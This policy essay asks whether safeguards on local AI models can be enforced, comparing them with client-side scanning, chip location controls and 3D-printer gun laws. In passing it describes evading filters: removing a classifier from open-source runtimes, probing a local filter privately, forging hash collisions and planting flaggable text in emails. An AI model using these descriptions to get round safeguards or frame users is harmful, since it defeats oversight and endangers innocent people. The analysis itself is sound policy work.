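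The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but Nvidia did not confirm this. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

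On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The measures therefore had a good chance of becoming law, but were not yet law on 5 December. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected in July, when lawmakers first moved to include the measures.

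Even if the bill passes, it will not restrict what anyone does with a language model. A location check does not show whether a GPU is running GLM-5.3 without its refusals or forecasting the weather. The bill also concerns exported chips, so it would not apply to an American who buys a card in the United States. It could still affect local AI indirectly, because if manufacturers build chips that must regularly send signed reports to keep working, a later government could ask for more information in those reports. That possibility is one reason people object to devices that someone other than the owner controls.

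### Who would be bound

A rule for new processors would not cover those already in use. Gomes accepts that these will keep running for years but argues that governments can still make progress. They phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals by setting rules for new production and waiting for the old products to disappear. Gomes also compares hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop every burglar.

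Old chips weaken the comparison with petrol because they become more useful as models improve. An RTX 5090 made before any new rule will run more capable models in 2028 than it can today, if somebody publishes suitable weights. Programs such as llama.cpp also run models on ordinary processors, so a rule that covered only AI chips would leave slower ways to run them. Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC dominate the supply of the best AI chips, which makes a rule easier to introduce, but Chinese companies such as Huawei design their own.

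Hardware also cannot seal the readable copies of GLM-5.3 or gpt-oss that people already have. Like a hardened or filtered model, a sealed one would restrain these users only while it was clearly better than the open alternatives.

A developer who ships only encrypted weights is no longer releasing an open-weight model in the usual sense, because people can download the file but can't read the numbers that make up the model. Users can still keep their data private, since a sealed model can run without an internet connection. But researchers can't examine the weights, businesses can't adapt them as they like, and users need the developer's permission to start the model. Casper and colleagues point out that companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for leading open-weight models. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for a company to seal its weights, but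 a company with that motive would probably have otherwise kept the model on its own servers.

Hardware could therefore restrict only people who own new, locked machines, want a model that exists only in sealed form, and lack the skill to break the seal. Even then, it would work only if nobody else had broken the seal and published the weights. A bank with a sealed Gemini server could be restricted in this way when using Gemini, but its staff could still buy an ordinary server and download a different model without a filter.

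## What did the dispute over client-side scanning establish?

Governments and technology companies have argued for years about whether people's phones should search for illegal material. Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device, usually before the device encrypts and sends it. Its supporters mainly want to find images of child sexual abuse. Like a safeguard on a local model, the scanner has to work on a machine whose owner may want to remove it.

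Facebook, Microsoft and other companies have long used their own servers to scan pictures that customers upload or send. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so the company cannot search it on its servers. A scanner on the phone can examine a picture before it is encrypted.

### How a phone checks a picture

One technique, matching, looks for copies of images that investigators have already catalogued. Possessing these images is a crime in many countries, but a few organisations may legally keep them, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. They give companies only a fingerprint of each image, called a perceptual hash.

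A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, producing a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality changes few of these digits, if any, so a copy still matches the original. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Apple's NeuralHash are more elaborate but serve the same purpose.

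Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in our pockets*, describe how matching would work on a device:

1. A child-protection organisation gives the company a list of hashes.
2. The company installs the list on every device through a software update, and updates it as the organisation adds images.
3. Software on the device calculates the hash of each picture and looks for it on the list.
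4. A match, or a set number of matches, alerts the company, which can check the pictures with a second program and a human reviewer.
5. The company reports confirmed cases to the authorities.

The other technique uses a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise illegal pictures. It can detect images that nobody has catalogued. Classifiers can also search text for signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them.

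### From Apple's plan to proposed laws

Apple published the first detailed design in August 2021. Its scanner would have checked only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, the company's online storage. In that respect the control was voluntary, because anyone, including the people it was supposed to catch, could have avoided it by turning that service off.

A hash could go on Apple's list only if organisations in two countries had supplied it. Encryption would have hidden any matches from Apple until an account had 30. Apple would then have received low-resolution copies of the matching pictures, compared them using a second, secret hash, and shown them to an employee before reporting anyone.

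Privacy groups and security researchers objected, and Apple postponed the plan within a month, then abandoned it in December 2022. The following year Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy, defended the decision with arguments the critics had used. He wrote that scanning would give attackers new openings and that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others.

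In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order a service to detect child sexual abuse images, whether catalogued or new. The proposal endorsed end-to-end encryption and did not prescribe a detection technique. Abelson and colleagues conclude that a service could obey such an order and keep its encryption only by scanning on users' devices.

Britain went further with the Online Safety Act 2023, which allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material in private messages as well as public posts. Signal said it would leave the country rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would rather be blocked there. Shortly before the bill passed, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where suitable technology existed, but the power stayed in the Act.

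### Evading a match and forcing one

*Bugs in our pockets*, first posted in 2021, is the most thorough case against client-side scanning. Its 14 authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern encryption. Several of them had already written reports opposing government access to encrypted messages, so they came to the subject with a view. But much of their argument rests on experiments that others can repeat.

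They argue first that people who share illegal images can evade the scanner. They cite a study by Jain and colleagues, which found that, for 99.9 per cent of the images tested, a change that a person would hardly notice could stop the scanner from recognising the picture. A looser definition of a match would catch more altered copies, but it would also flag more innocent pictures than people could review. Many different changes worked, so blocking one kind would leave others.

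Attackers can also evade a scanner on a company's server, but they have to guess how it works and can make only a limited number of attempts. When the scanner is on their own phone, they have the scanner itself and can test altered pictures on it in private until one passes. If the scanner is part of a single app, they can also switch to another app.

This evidence shows that a determined person can beat the scanner, but many offenders are not careful. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in one year, although its scanning was publicly known. Abelson and colleagues reply that nobody publishes proper figures on how many reports lead to investigations or convictions. Without them, it is hard to say how much crime scanning prevents by catching careless people.

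The second argument is that someone can make an innocent picture match the list. Apple had already shipped a version of NeuralHash in iOS 14, and programmers worked out how it operated in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code being published, anonymous people had created harmless pictures with the same hashes as chosen targets, and they released a toolkit for making more.

An attacker could send such pictures to a journalist to get them into trouble, or to thousands of people to overwhelm the reviewers. Under Apple's design, either attack would have required forgeries that also fooled the secret second hash. Framing someone would have taken 30 of these, and a reviewer would still have had to mistake harmless pictures for real matches. Overwhelming the reviewers is more plausible because it would not have required any reviewer to make a mistake.

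Planting real abuse images would be a more dangerous way to frame someone and would require no forgery. Abelson and colleagues note that in 2023 WhatsApp saved incoming pictures to the phone's photo library by default, and that malicious software could put images there without the owner noticing. They acknowledge that server-side scanning already has this weakness.

### The list, its scope and the scanner itself

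Phone owners also cannot find out which images the scanner is meant to detect. The law forbids them to see the images, and a hash doesn't reveal whether it came from an abuse picture or a photo of a protest. Apple responded to this problem by requiring that each hash be on lists from two countries. Abelson and colleagues point out that governments can cooperate, and ask what Apple would have done if Russia and Belarus had submitted a joint list.

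They also describe a subtler method, in which someone alters a genuine abuse image until its hash matches that of a political photo, then makes sure that child-protection organisations receive it. Their staff see a real abuse image and correctly add it to the list. Every phone with the political photo then produces a match. Checking the pictures on the list would not expose the trick, because each of them is illegal.

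The fourth objection is that a government can widen the search once the scanner is in place. A phone that can find one kind of picture can find another if it is given a new list. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but it has given in to governments on other matters. It moved its Chinese customers' online data to centres under a state-owned company and removed a Russian opposition voting app from its store.

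This objection is partly a prediction, but it has precedents. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist material, so that they could match it much as they already matched abuse images. In arguing for scanning, the EU has discussed terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Searching for those crimes means reading text. Abelson and colleagues mention that Europol, the EU's police agency, searches for about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. Searching ordinary phones for such words would probably flag hunters, journalists and crime novelists.

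These examples don't show that every scanner will expand in this way. Abelson and colleagues cite the software that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes as a control with a narrow, fixed purpose. But that software only blocks the copy, while Apple's scanner could have sent people's pictures to the company and led it to report them to the authorities.

A client-side scanner is itself a security risk. To search every app, it would have to be part of the operating system, where it could in principle read passwords, copy files or turn on the microphone. A criminal who found a flaw in the scanner could do the same on every phone that had it. Anyone who took over the update system could also send out a malicious program or a false list of material to search for. French and Dutch police used this kind of attack against EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, when they took control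 of its update server and used it to read users' messages.

Green Dam, a Chinese program from 2009, had several of these faults. The government ordered it installed on new personal computers and presented it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. A programming error let any website a user visited take control of the computer. Abelson and colleagues concede that Apple's design made this kind of attack much less likely, because its scanner did not have unrestricted access to the phone.

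### One billion images a day

A scanner also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it, and even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large service. Suppose people send a billion images a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. A scanner that detects 90 per cent of the illegal images raises 900 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legal images, it raises about a million false ones.

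More than 99.9 per cent of this scanner's alarms would be false. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each flagged picture, checking them all would take 2,800 hours a day, or full shifts for about 350 people. The reviewers would also see a million legal, private pictures a day.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Abelson and colleagues use one in a thousand as an illustration, but matching known images can be far more accurate. In its *Security Threat Model Review* (2021), Apple reported that NeuralHash had wrongly matched three of 100 million test pictures, though the company assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. The table applies all three rates to the same billion images and assumes that the scanner detects 90 per cent of the illegal ones in each case.

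| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 3 in 100 million | 900 | about 30 | 97% |

Waiting for 30 matches before flagging an account reduces the errors further. At one false match per million pictures, someone with 10,000 photos would have 0.01 false matches on average, so reaching 30 by chance is practically impossible. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. But at one false match per thousand pictures, someone with 30,000 innocent photos would have 30 false matches on average, and about an even chance of reaching the threshold.

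These estimates treat errors as independent, which is too optimistic. If one photo from a burst of nearly identical shots wrongly matches an image on the list, the others may too. The estimates also leave out deliberate forgeries, for which the rate of accidental errors is irrelevant.

### The case for scanning

The arithmetic supports part of what child-protection groups say. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a news summary, the IWF argued in November 2025 that companies already match known images, and that the method works well and respects people's privacy. The claim about accuracy is reasonable when nobody is trying to deceive the scanner. The claim about privacy is partly right, since a well-designed matching system reveals nothing about pictures that don't match, but users have to trust that the list of known images contains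 only what the organisations say it does.

Matching cannot find new images, though, which may show abuse that is still going on. Some children's groups therefore want companies to be able to look for new material and grooming as well. That requires classifiers, whose error rates are harder to keep low. Abelson and colleagues add that most abuse material has been video for some years, so a system that checks only still images would miss much of it.

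*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, is the best-known technical defence of scanning. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and Robinson held a senior technical post at its parent organisation, the intelligence agency GCHQ. They wrote in a personal capacity. Their employer, the state, had an interest in the outcome, but they knew the technology well.

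Levy and Robinson objected to treating online child abuse as a single problem. Offenders who trade old images, adults who groom children, and teenagers who send each other nude pictures present different risks, and a technique that suits one case may be wrong for another. They found no reason client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations, though they accepted that it needed more work. They suggested giving child-protection groups in several countries a say over the list of images to scan for, to stop a government from adding other pictures.

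Such an arrangement would make it harder for one government to add material secretly. It would not catch an abuse image that someone had altered to match a political photo, because every group would approve it. It also would not help if a parliament openly passed a law widening the search. Levy and Robinson could answer that citizens in a democracy have ways to resist such a law, but Abelson and colleagues think it very dangerous to rely on the law alone.

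Police also argue that scanning produces evidence they would not otherwise get. In March 2026 an EU rule that allowed companies to scan private messages voluntarily was about to expire. Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, warned that investigations would suffer, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Her warning was about scanning on companies' servers. It shows that police value the reports, but it doesn't show that scanning on phones would work as well.

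Abelson and colleagues conclude that no design can give the police substantial benefits without seriously endangering law-abiding people. The experiments support the technical part of that conclusion, at least for offenders who try to hide. The rest is a judgement about how much risk to millions of people is acceptable to catch careless offenders, and reasonable people can disagree about that even if they accept the experimental results.

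### Where the European talks stand

The EU member governments' negotiating position of 26 November 2025 dropped the explicit duty for companies to scan everyone's messages, according to an article quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Opponents said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

Scanning is "voluntary" here in the sense that the company chooses whether to do it. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo voluntarily scan private messages. Their users cannot turn the scanning off and can only move to another service. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, objects that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies may choose whether to carry it out.

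De Bolle wanted to keep the earlier rule, but it expired on 3 April 2026. In July the EU adopted a replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, which allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. The regulation does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages and is meant as a stopgap until the EU agrees on a permanent law.

By 1 December, negotiators for the permanent law had also provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. They still disagreed about what else companies may scan. At least nine member states wanted to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known material, in specific users' messages and with prior approval.

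The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, wrote in its report on the talks of 29 September that it had no mandate to accept this, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). In November it apparently considered bypassing the Parliament's negotiators, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

The exclusion of encrypted messages may not last. Reuter reports on a leaked document, published on 1 December, in which Ireland, the Council's chair, proposes removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against scanning without suspicion, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament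 who campaigns against the law.

Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their position. The next trilogue, a three-way negotiation between the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, was due on 8 December. Reuter thought it was far from certain to produce a deal. If the talks fail, the interim regulation will still apply until April 2028.

The scientific objections evidently did not settle the matter by themselves. Governments dropped a general duty to scan after years of opposition from the Parliament, companies and campaigners as well as researchers. The French government's representative described leaving out encrypted messages as a concession to the Parliament. A future government with different priorities could ask for such a duty again.

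### A scanner that warns its user

In 2026 WhatsApp began testing a different kind of scanner, called Scam Alert. It uses a small AI model on the phone to look for signs of fraud in messages from people who are not in the user's contacts. If it finds any, it shows the user a warning that the sender can't see. The user can then block the sender, report the message or continue the conversation.

The feature is optional, and it doesn't automatically report anything about individual messages to WhatsApp or its owner, Meta. Meta receives only approximate totals of how many warnings people saw and how they responded. Those totals pass through trusted execution environments (TEEs), the sealed computing areas that researchers have broken into with cheap equipment. Meta accepts that TEEs are not perfectly secure and says it has added other protections so that an attacker can't single out one user.

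Scam Alert avoids most of the objections to Apple's plan:

| Question | Apple's 2021 plan | WhatsApp's Scam Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a match? | Apple, after 30 matches, and possibly the authorities | The user |
| Can outsiders examine what it looks for? | No, because the images are illegal | Yes, because Meta publishes the model's weights |
| What does a false alarm lead to? | An employee may look at private pictures | An unnecessary warning, which the user can dismiss |
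| Can the owner turn it off? | Yes, by giving up iCloud Photos | Yes, without losing anything else |

Publishing the weights only helps if every phone receives the same model. Meta therefore records each version in a public log before releasing it, and Cloudflare, an outside company, signs it. The phone will not install a model that isn't in the log. To target one person with a special version, Meta would have to publish that version where researchers could find it.

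The published weights also help fraudsters, who can test messages on the model until one gets past it. Scam Alert has no better defence against this than Apple's scanner had against altered pictures. But the phone's owner doesn't want the fraud to succeed, and so has no reason to work against Scam Alert.

Apple made a similar distinction. Along with its plan to report abuse images, it had announced a feature that warns children when they are about to send or receive a nude picture. The original version would also have alerted the parents of younger children. Abelson and colleagues feared that such alerts could reveal a child's sexuality to parents who didn't yet know. Apple dropped the alerts to parents and kept the warnings.

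Neither feature restrains an owner who wants to do harm. A fraudster can leave Scam Alert off and still send messages, and detection then depends on the recipient's phone.

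## Do the objections to client-side scanning apply to safeguards on local AI models?

Sokhansanj comes closest to comparing client-side scanning with controls on local models. Sokhansanj argues that telling lawful from harmful uses would require the authorities to monitor personal computers, which would be impractical and violate people's rights. But nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether each objection to scanning applies to local AI. The comparison below is therefore original analysis, except where it names a source.

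To test the objections against a specific rule, suppose a law required every program that runs a language model to pass each prompt and answer through a government-approved classifier.

### How the rule would work

California adopted a similar rule for 3D printers in autumn 2026, when AB 2047, which is meant to stop people from printing guns, became law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) analysed a version under which a printer would not start a job until an algorithm had determined that the file would not produce a firearm or illegal parts. The hypothetical rule would apply the same kind of check to prompts.

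The government could set standards for the classifier without writing it. In the version of AB 2047 that the California Senate Public Safety Committee analysed, the state's Department of Justice publishes performance standards for the algorithms, and manufacturers submit an attestation for each 3D printer model they intend to sell in the state. The finished law is slower to take effect. Its main requirement cannot start until the standards body ASTM acts, and existing printers are exempt, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026).

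Two parts of this arrangement would be harder to apply to language models. What counts as a dangerous request changes as models gain new abilities, so the classifier would need frequent updates. An offline computer would keep using the old version unless the program stopped working after a certain date. It is also unclear who would submit the attestation. Printers have manufacturers, but volunteers and dozens of companies have contributed to llama.cpp, the free program behind much local AI. Lee and colleagues count 104 model families that it can run, on 17 kinds of hardware.

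Nothing technical would stop someone from removing the classifier. The makers of llama.cpp publish its source code under a licence that lets anyone change it. A programmer could take out the part that calls the classifier, rebuild the program and share the result. Copies made before the rule would also keep working. Locked chips could block both the altered program and the old copies, but they would bring all the drawbacks of sealed hardware.

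The remaining option is to punish people who remove safeguards. The version of AB 2047 before the Public Safety Committee made it a crime to disable a printer's block with the intent to make firearms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the law, had warned that an earlier draft effectively criminalised any open-source replacement for a printer's built-in software. Requiring intent protects someone who replaces the software to get better prints. A similar clause would protect people who remove a language classifier because it is slow, but prosecutors would have to prove each person's intent. It would also remain open whether a constitution would allow such an offence.

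Legislators might also exempt open-source programs altogether, as California did with a 2025 law that requires operating systems to ask for the user's age during setup and pass an age range to apps. Developers of Linux, a family of free operating systems, objected that volunteers maintain many versions and that some have no central user accounts (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). Legislators then revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it, and Colorado did much the same.

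Slater considers this sensible because the duty still falls on companies that can carry it out. That may be right for age checks, since most people use Windows, iOS or Android. But the same exemption in the classifier rule would cover llama.cpp itself, and the rule would apply only to apps whose makers keep control of the code.

### Blocking and reporting

The law would also have to specify what happens when the classifier finds a match.

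| Version | What the user receives | Who else learns of the match | Does it work offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only | A refusal | Nobody | Yes |
| Block and report | A refusal | Whoever receives the reports | The block works, but the report has to wait |
| Report only | The model's answer | Whoever receives the reports | No |

Investigators might prefer that the program report a request without blocking it, because a refusal warns the suspect. But the model would then give the dangerous help, and the police would have to act before the person used it. With or without blocking, a user could avoid being reported by staying offline. The law could require the program to connect regularly, but the ability to work offline is one of the main benefits of local models.

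Someone also has to review the reports. Apple planned to use its own employees, but a volunteer-run program has none, so the government would have to set up a review office or pay a contractor. Private prompts would then go directly from people's computers to the state or its contractor.

The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, published in September 2026, sets out plans for a law requiring phones and tablets to prevent anyone under 18 from taking, viewing or sending nude images. The filter would be on by default, and only adults who had proved their age could turn it off. The announcement requires devices to block images but includes no duty to report anyone.

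Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" to this problem, quoted in The Next Web's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026). He also warned that it would create an infrastructure for scanning messages. A program that recognises and blocks a picture needs only a small change to report it as well.

### Thoughts that were never sent

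The privacy objection is much stronger for local models if the classifier reports matches. Most proposals for client-side scanning cover content that people are about to send or store elsewhere, but a prompt to a local model may never leave the user's computer.

People also write prompts differently from messages. Many prompts are unfinished thoughts, like diary entries. Someone might describe a violent fantasy because it frightens them, draft a confession and delete it, or ask how poisoners avoid detection because they are writing a novel or suspect a relative. A reviewer would not know why the person wrote the prompt or what they decided afterwards. If prompts could be reviewed, some people would presumably stop asking, including some who were looking for a reason not to act.

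A test from Abelson and colleagues supports this distinction. They treat a system as private or public according to its purpose, so a file server in someone's home is private because it extends that person's own storage. By the same test, a local model is a private space even if it runs on a powerful home server.

A supporter of reporting could point out that millions of people already type such thoughts into hosted chatbots, whose providers keep logs. But those people have at least agreed to the provider's terms, and local users often run their own models to avoid those terms. The therapist who used a local model to protect patients' words would have to give up either the model or their privacy.

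A filter that only blocks avoids the worst of this, because nobody else sees the prompt. It still adds another program that handles everything the user types into the model. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp that let one authorised user of a shared server restore another user's conversation, which shows that running a model locally does not by itself keep prompts confidential. A badly written filter could create similar leaks. But the security objection is weaker for local models, because a filter would need access only to prompts and answers, whereas a phone-wide scanner might need access to every app.

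### More false alarms, with milder consequences

Child-protection groups compile lists of known images for scanners to match, but a similar list of forbidden prompts wouldn't be useful because people can ask for the same thing in endless different words. The rule would therefore depend on a classifier that judges meaning, which would make more mistakes than image matching does.

Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, describes a related problem with 3D printers and concludes that gun parts can't be detected reliably. These parts often have the same shape as harmless ones, and a model of a hand drill looks somewhat like a weapon. Language at least gives a classifier some context, though not always enough to tell security work from crime.

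The consequences of scanning depend heavily on what happens after a classifier flags a prompt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 million people each send 20 prompts a day to local models, and 2,000 of those 200 million prompts are requests for help with a serious crime. If the classifier detects 90 per cent of the criminal prompts and wrongly flags one in 200 of the others, it raises 1,800 true alarms and about a million false ones each day.

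If the classifier only blocks, the average user gets one mistaken refusal every ten days. If it reports, reviewers receive a million innocent people's prompts every day, and 99.8 per cent of what they read is false alarms. A false alarm therefore does far less harm under blocking, though the harm would not be evenly spread. A nurse asking about overdoses or a security specialist studying a break-in might be refused several times a day. According to The Next Web, the companies facing Britain's law have a similar worry about holiday photos and pictures that patients send to doctors.

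Blocking also removes most of the reward for framing someone. People often ask a model to summarise emails and documents that others wrote, so an attacker could send an email containing text that the classifier is sure to flag when the recipient's model processes it. Reporting could bring an innocent recipient to the attention of the police, whereas blocking would only leave them without a summary.

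### Who decides what the classifier looks for

The objection to secret criteria is slightly weaker for a language classifier than for a list of abuse images, because a classifier could be more open to inspection. The government could publish the classifier's weights, and researchers could test it with lawful questions about elections or protests to see which ones it blocked. But the weights would not show why it blocked a question, and the government would have good reason to keep some of the training examples secret, since a collection of detailed requests about biological weapons could itself be dangerous.

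Users could test different wordings against a blocking classifier in private, as offenders can test altered pictures against a client-side scanner. Keeping the classifier's weights secret would hardly prevent this, because the classifier has to run on the user's machine and the user sees whether each attempt is blocked.

The government could still widen the search by approving a new version. Abelson and colleagues warn that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They imagine courts first ordering devices to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners then suing to have copied material blocked. Both steps involve blocking rather than reporting, so a law that left out reporting would not prevent them.

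A language classifier might be especially easy to extend, because it already processes text on every subject. Sokhansanj notes that China requires providers of generative AI services to screen for harmful content and promote "socialist core values". A Chinese version of the classifier rule would presumably apply the same standards to local models, and other governments could add whatever their own laws forbid.

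If the classifier were expanded to block more content, users would at least notice the program refusing ordinary questions. They might never notice the expansion if the classifier silently reported matches and let the model answer.

### Evasion without a messaging company

Evasion is the objection that becomes much stronger for safeguards on local models. If WhatsApp had to scan pictures, it could put the scanner in its next update and stop older or altered versions from connecting. Offenders could switch to another app, but the people they exchange pictures with would have to switch too. These obstacles would not stop a determined group, but they would keep most people on the official app.

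A program for running a local model works even if no one else uses it and no company's server accepts it. Someone who finds a version without the classifier can switch to it right away and keep the same model. Lee and colleagues studied the r/LocalLLaMA forum and found that members build their own systems by combining models with tools from the community. People who are used to choosing every component can easily leave out the classifier.

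Britain can plan a nudity filter because Apple's iOS and Google's Android run most of the country's smartphones. Local AI also has a few central organisations, as the other study by Lee and colleagues shows. Popular apps such as LM Studio depend on llama.cpp, whose core team joined the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2026. The study finds that Hugging Face is close to becoming an "obligatory passage point" for people who want to find, convert and run open models.

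If Hugging Face had to add the classifier to the official version of llama.cpp, it could reach a large share of local users with one update. But it could not make them install the update or stop others from maintaining a version without the classifier. The company has much more influence over what people use by default than over what they can use if they object.

The rule would therefore mostly burden people who already comply. They would get slower answers, less free memory and mistaken refusals, while the people the rule was aimed at used another version. EFF argues that California's printer law "only inconveniences people following the law", partly because someone who wants to print guns can build a printer from common components. Building a printer takes parts and some skill, whereas an unfiltered program can be copied for free.

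### What it is worth to bind casual users

EFF's "only" is too strong, however, because some people misuse a model without preparing. A teenager in crisis may ask for dangerous advice, or an angry person may look for a way to hurt someone and lose interest the next day. Such people use whatever program is already on the computer. A compulsory filter could stop some of them even if every expert avoided it, just as Facebook's scanning caught many offenders who knew, or could have known, about it.

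The rule would help most with models whose own refusals are weak. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) reports that some small models meant for personal devices gave harmful answers to openly malicious requests that used no special wording. It proposes a filter that checks prompts on the device, so the user's words stay there. This is a technical proposal for developers, not a legal duty, but it suggests that a filter could make some difference for people who never change the default. The filter would add much less to a model that already refuses nearly all such requests.

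Sokhansanj's alternative, an "ethical runtime environment", might achieve much of this without compelling the user. It is a set of optional limits that a user such as the nurse could adjust or turn off. When the model crossed a limit, the environment could stop it and continue only if the user expressly agreed, which would still put an obstacle in the way of an impulsive user. A parent could set limits for a child, and a therapist could block answers that might harm a patient. A law could require app makers to include such limits and switch them on, though Sokhansanj wants communities of users and developers to encourage them instead.

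Whether a compulsory rule is justified depends largely on who makes the harmful requests. If people who would keep the filter make half of them, and the filter catches 90 per cent of those it checks, the rule stops 45 per cent of all harmful requests. If those people make only one in 20, it stops 4.5 per cent. Since a few skilled users could cause most of the serious damage, the reduction in harm might in either case be smaller than the share of requests stopped. Nobody has published data showing which case is closer to the truth.

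Researchers could collect some of this evidence. The maker of a popular app could switch a filter on for a random half of its new users and, with their consent, record how many turned it off or left for another app. Nurses, security specialists and other volunteers could provide real prompts for measuring mistaken refusals. Police and court records might show whether people who used local models to commit crimes looked for an unrestricted version or used the first program they found. If a high proportion used unmodified programs, that would be good evidence for the rule, especially in cases where someone was badly hurt.

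California's law may eventually provide a partial test. Because existing printers are exempt, investigators could compare how often guns come from old printers, from new ones that still have the block, and from new ones whose owners have removed it. But the main requirement has not taken effect yet, and even a clear success would be weak evidence about language models, because a printer is much harder to replace than a program.

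## Can the law make a safeguard on a private machine compulsory?

Legislatures ban things people do at home even though police can't see most of them, and they could ban removing a model's safeguards too. A law on local models could punish people for having a forbidden model, removing a safeguard or breaking the developer's licence. It could also forbid companies to sell machines without a built-in block. Lawmakers and companies have tried all of these, mostly for images, copyright and guns, so there is some record of what each achieves.

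### Banning possession

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program or information in electronic form, so the offence covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years. People accused of possession have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the file was, or if somebody sent it to them unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

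The offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the model, not on whether the model has safeguards. On this wording, a person who removes a model's refusals to write horror stories does not commit the offence. The UK government's child sexual abuse material factsheet (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise models to produce abuse images, for example by training them on such images or on the likeness of a particular child. It adds that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

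The government mainly argues that the offence closes a gap in the law. Britain already banned the images, but the models optimised to produce them were legal, and offenders sold them at a large profit. Under the new offence, police could charge a seller who keeps a model but no images. The Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

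The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official online text still listed section 72 as not in force, so there are no convictions yet by which to judge it.

Another part of the Act suggests how police might find such a model. Border officers who reasonably suspect a traveller of carrying abuse images can require them to unlock their devices. A scan of about 15 seconds then looks for files from a national database of known material. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70 per cent, or about 31, yielded useful intelligence. However, the factsheet doesn't explain how officers chose these travellers, and about a fifth of those asked refused.

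The scan would presumably miss someone who carried a model but no catalogued images. But a traveller who refuses without good reason to unlock a device commits an offence, and officers can then seize the device and examine everything on it. They might find a model that way, but only because they already suspected its owner of something else.

In the American case *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors allege that a Wisconsin man made abuse images with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Investigators learned of him after Instagram reported an account that had sent such pictures to a 15-year-old boy, so this case also began with something other than the model. They searched his laptop afterwards.

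A possession offence will therefore probably work mainly as an extra charge against people the police find through images, sales or contact with children. The offence is still useful against sellers, who have to advertise. Someone who uses such a model alone and shares nothing has less reason to worry about it.

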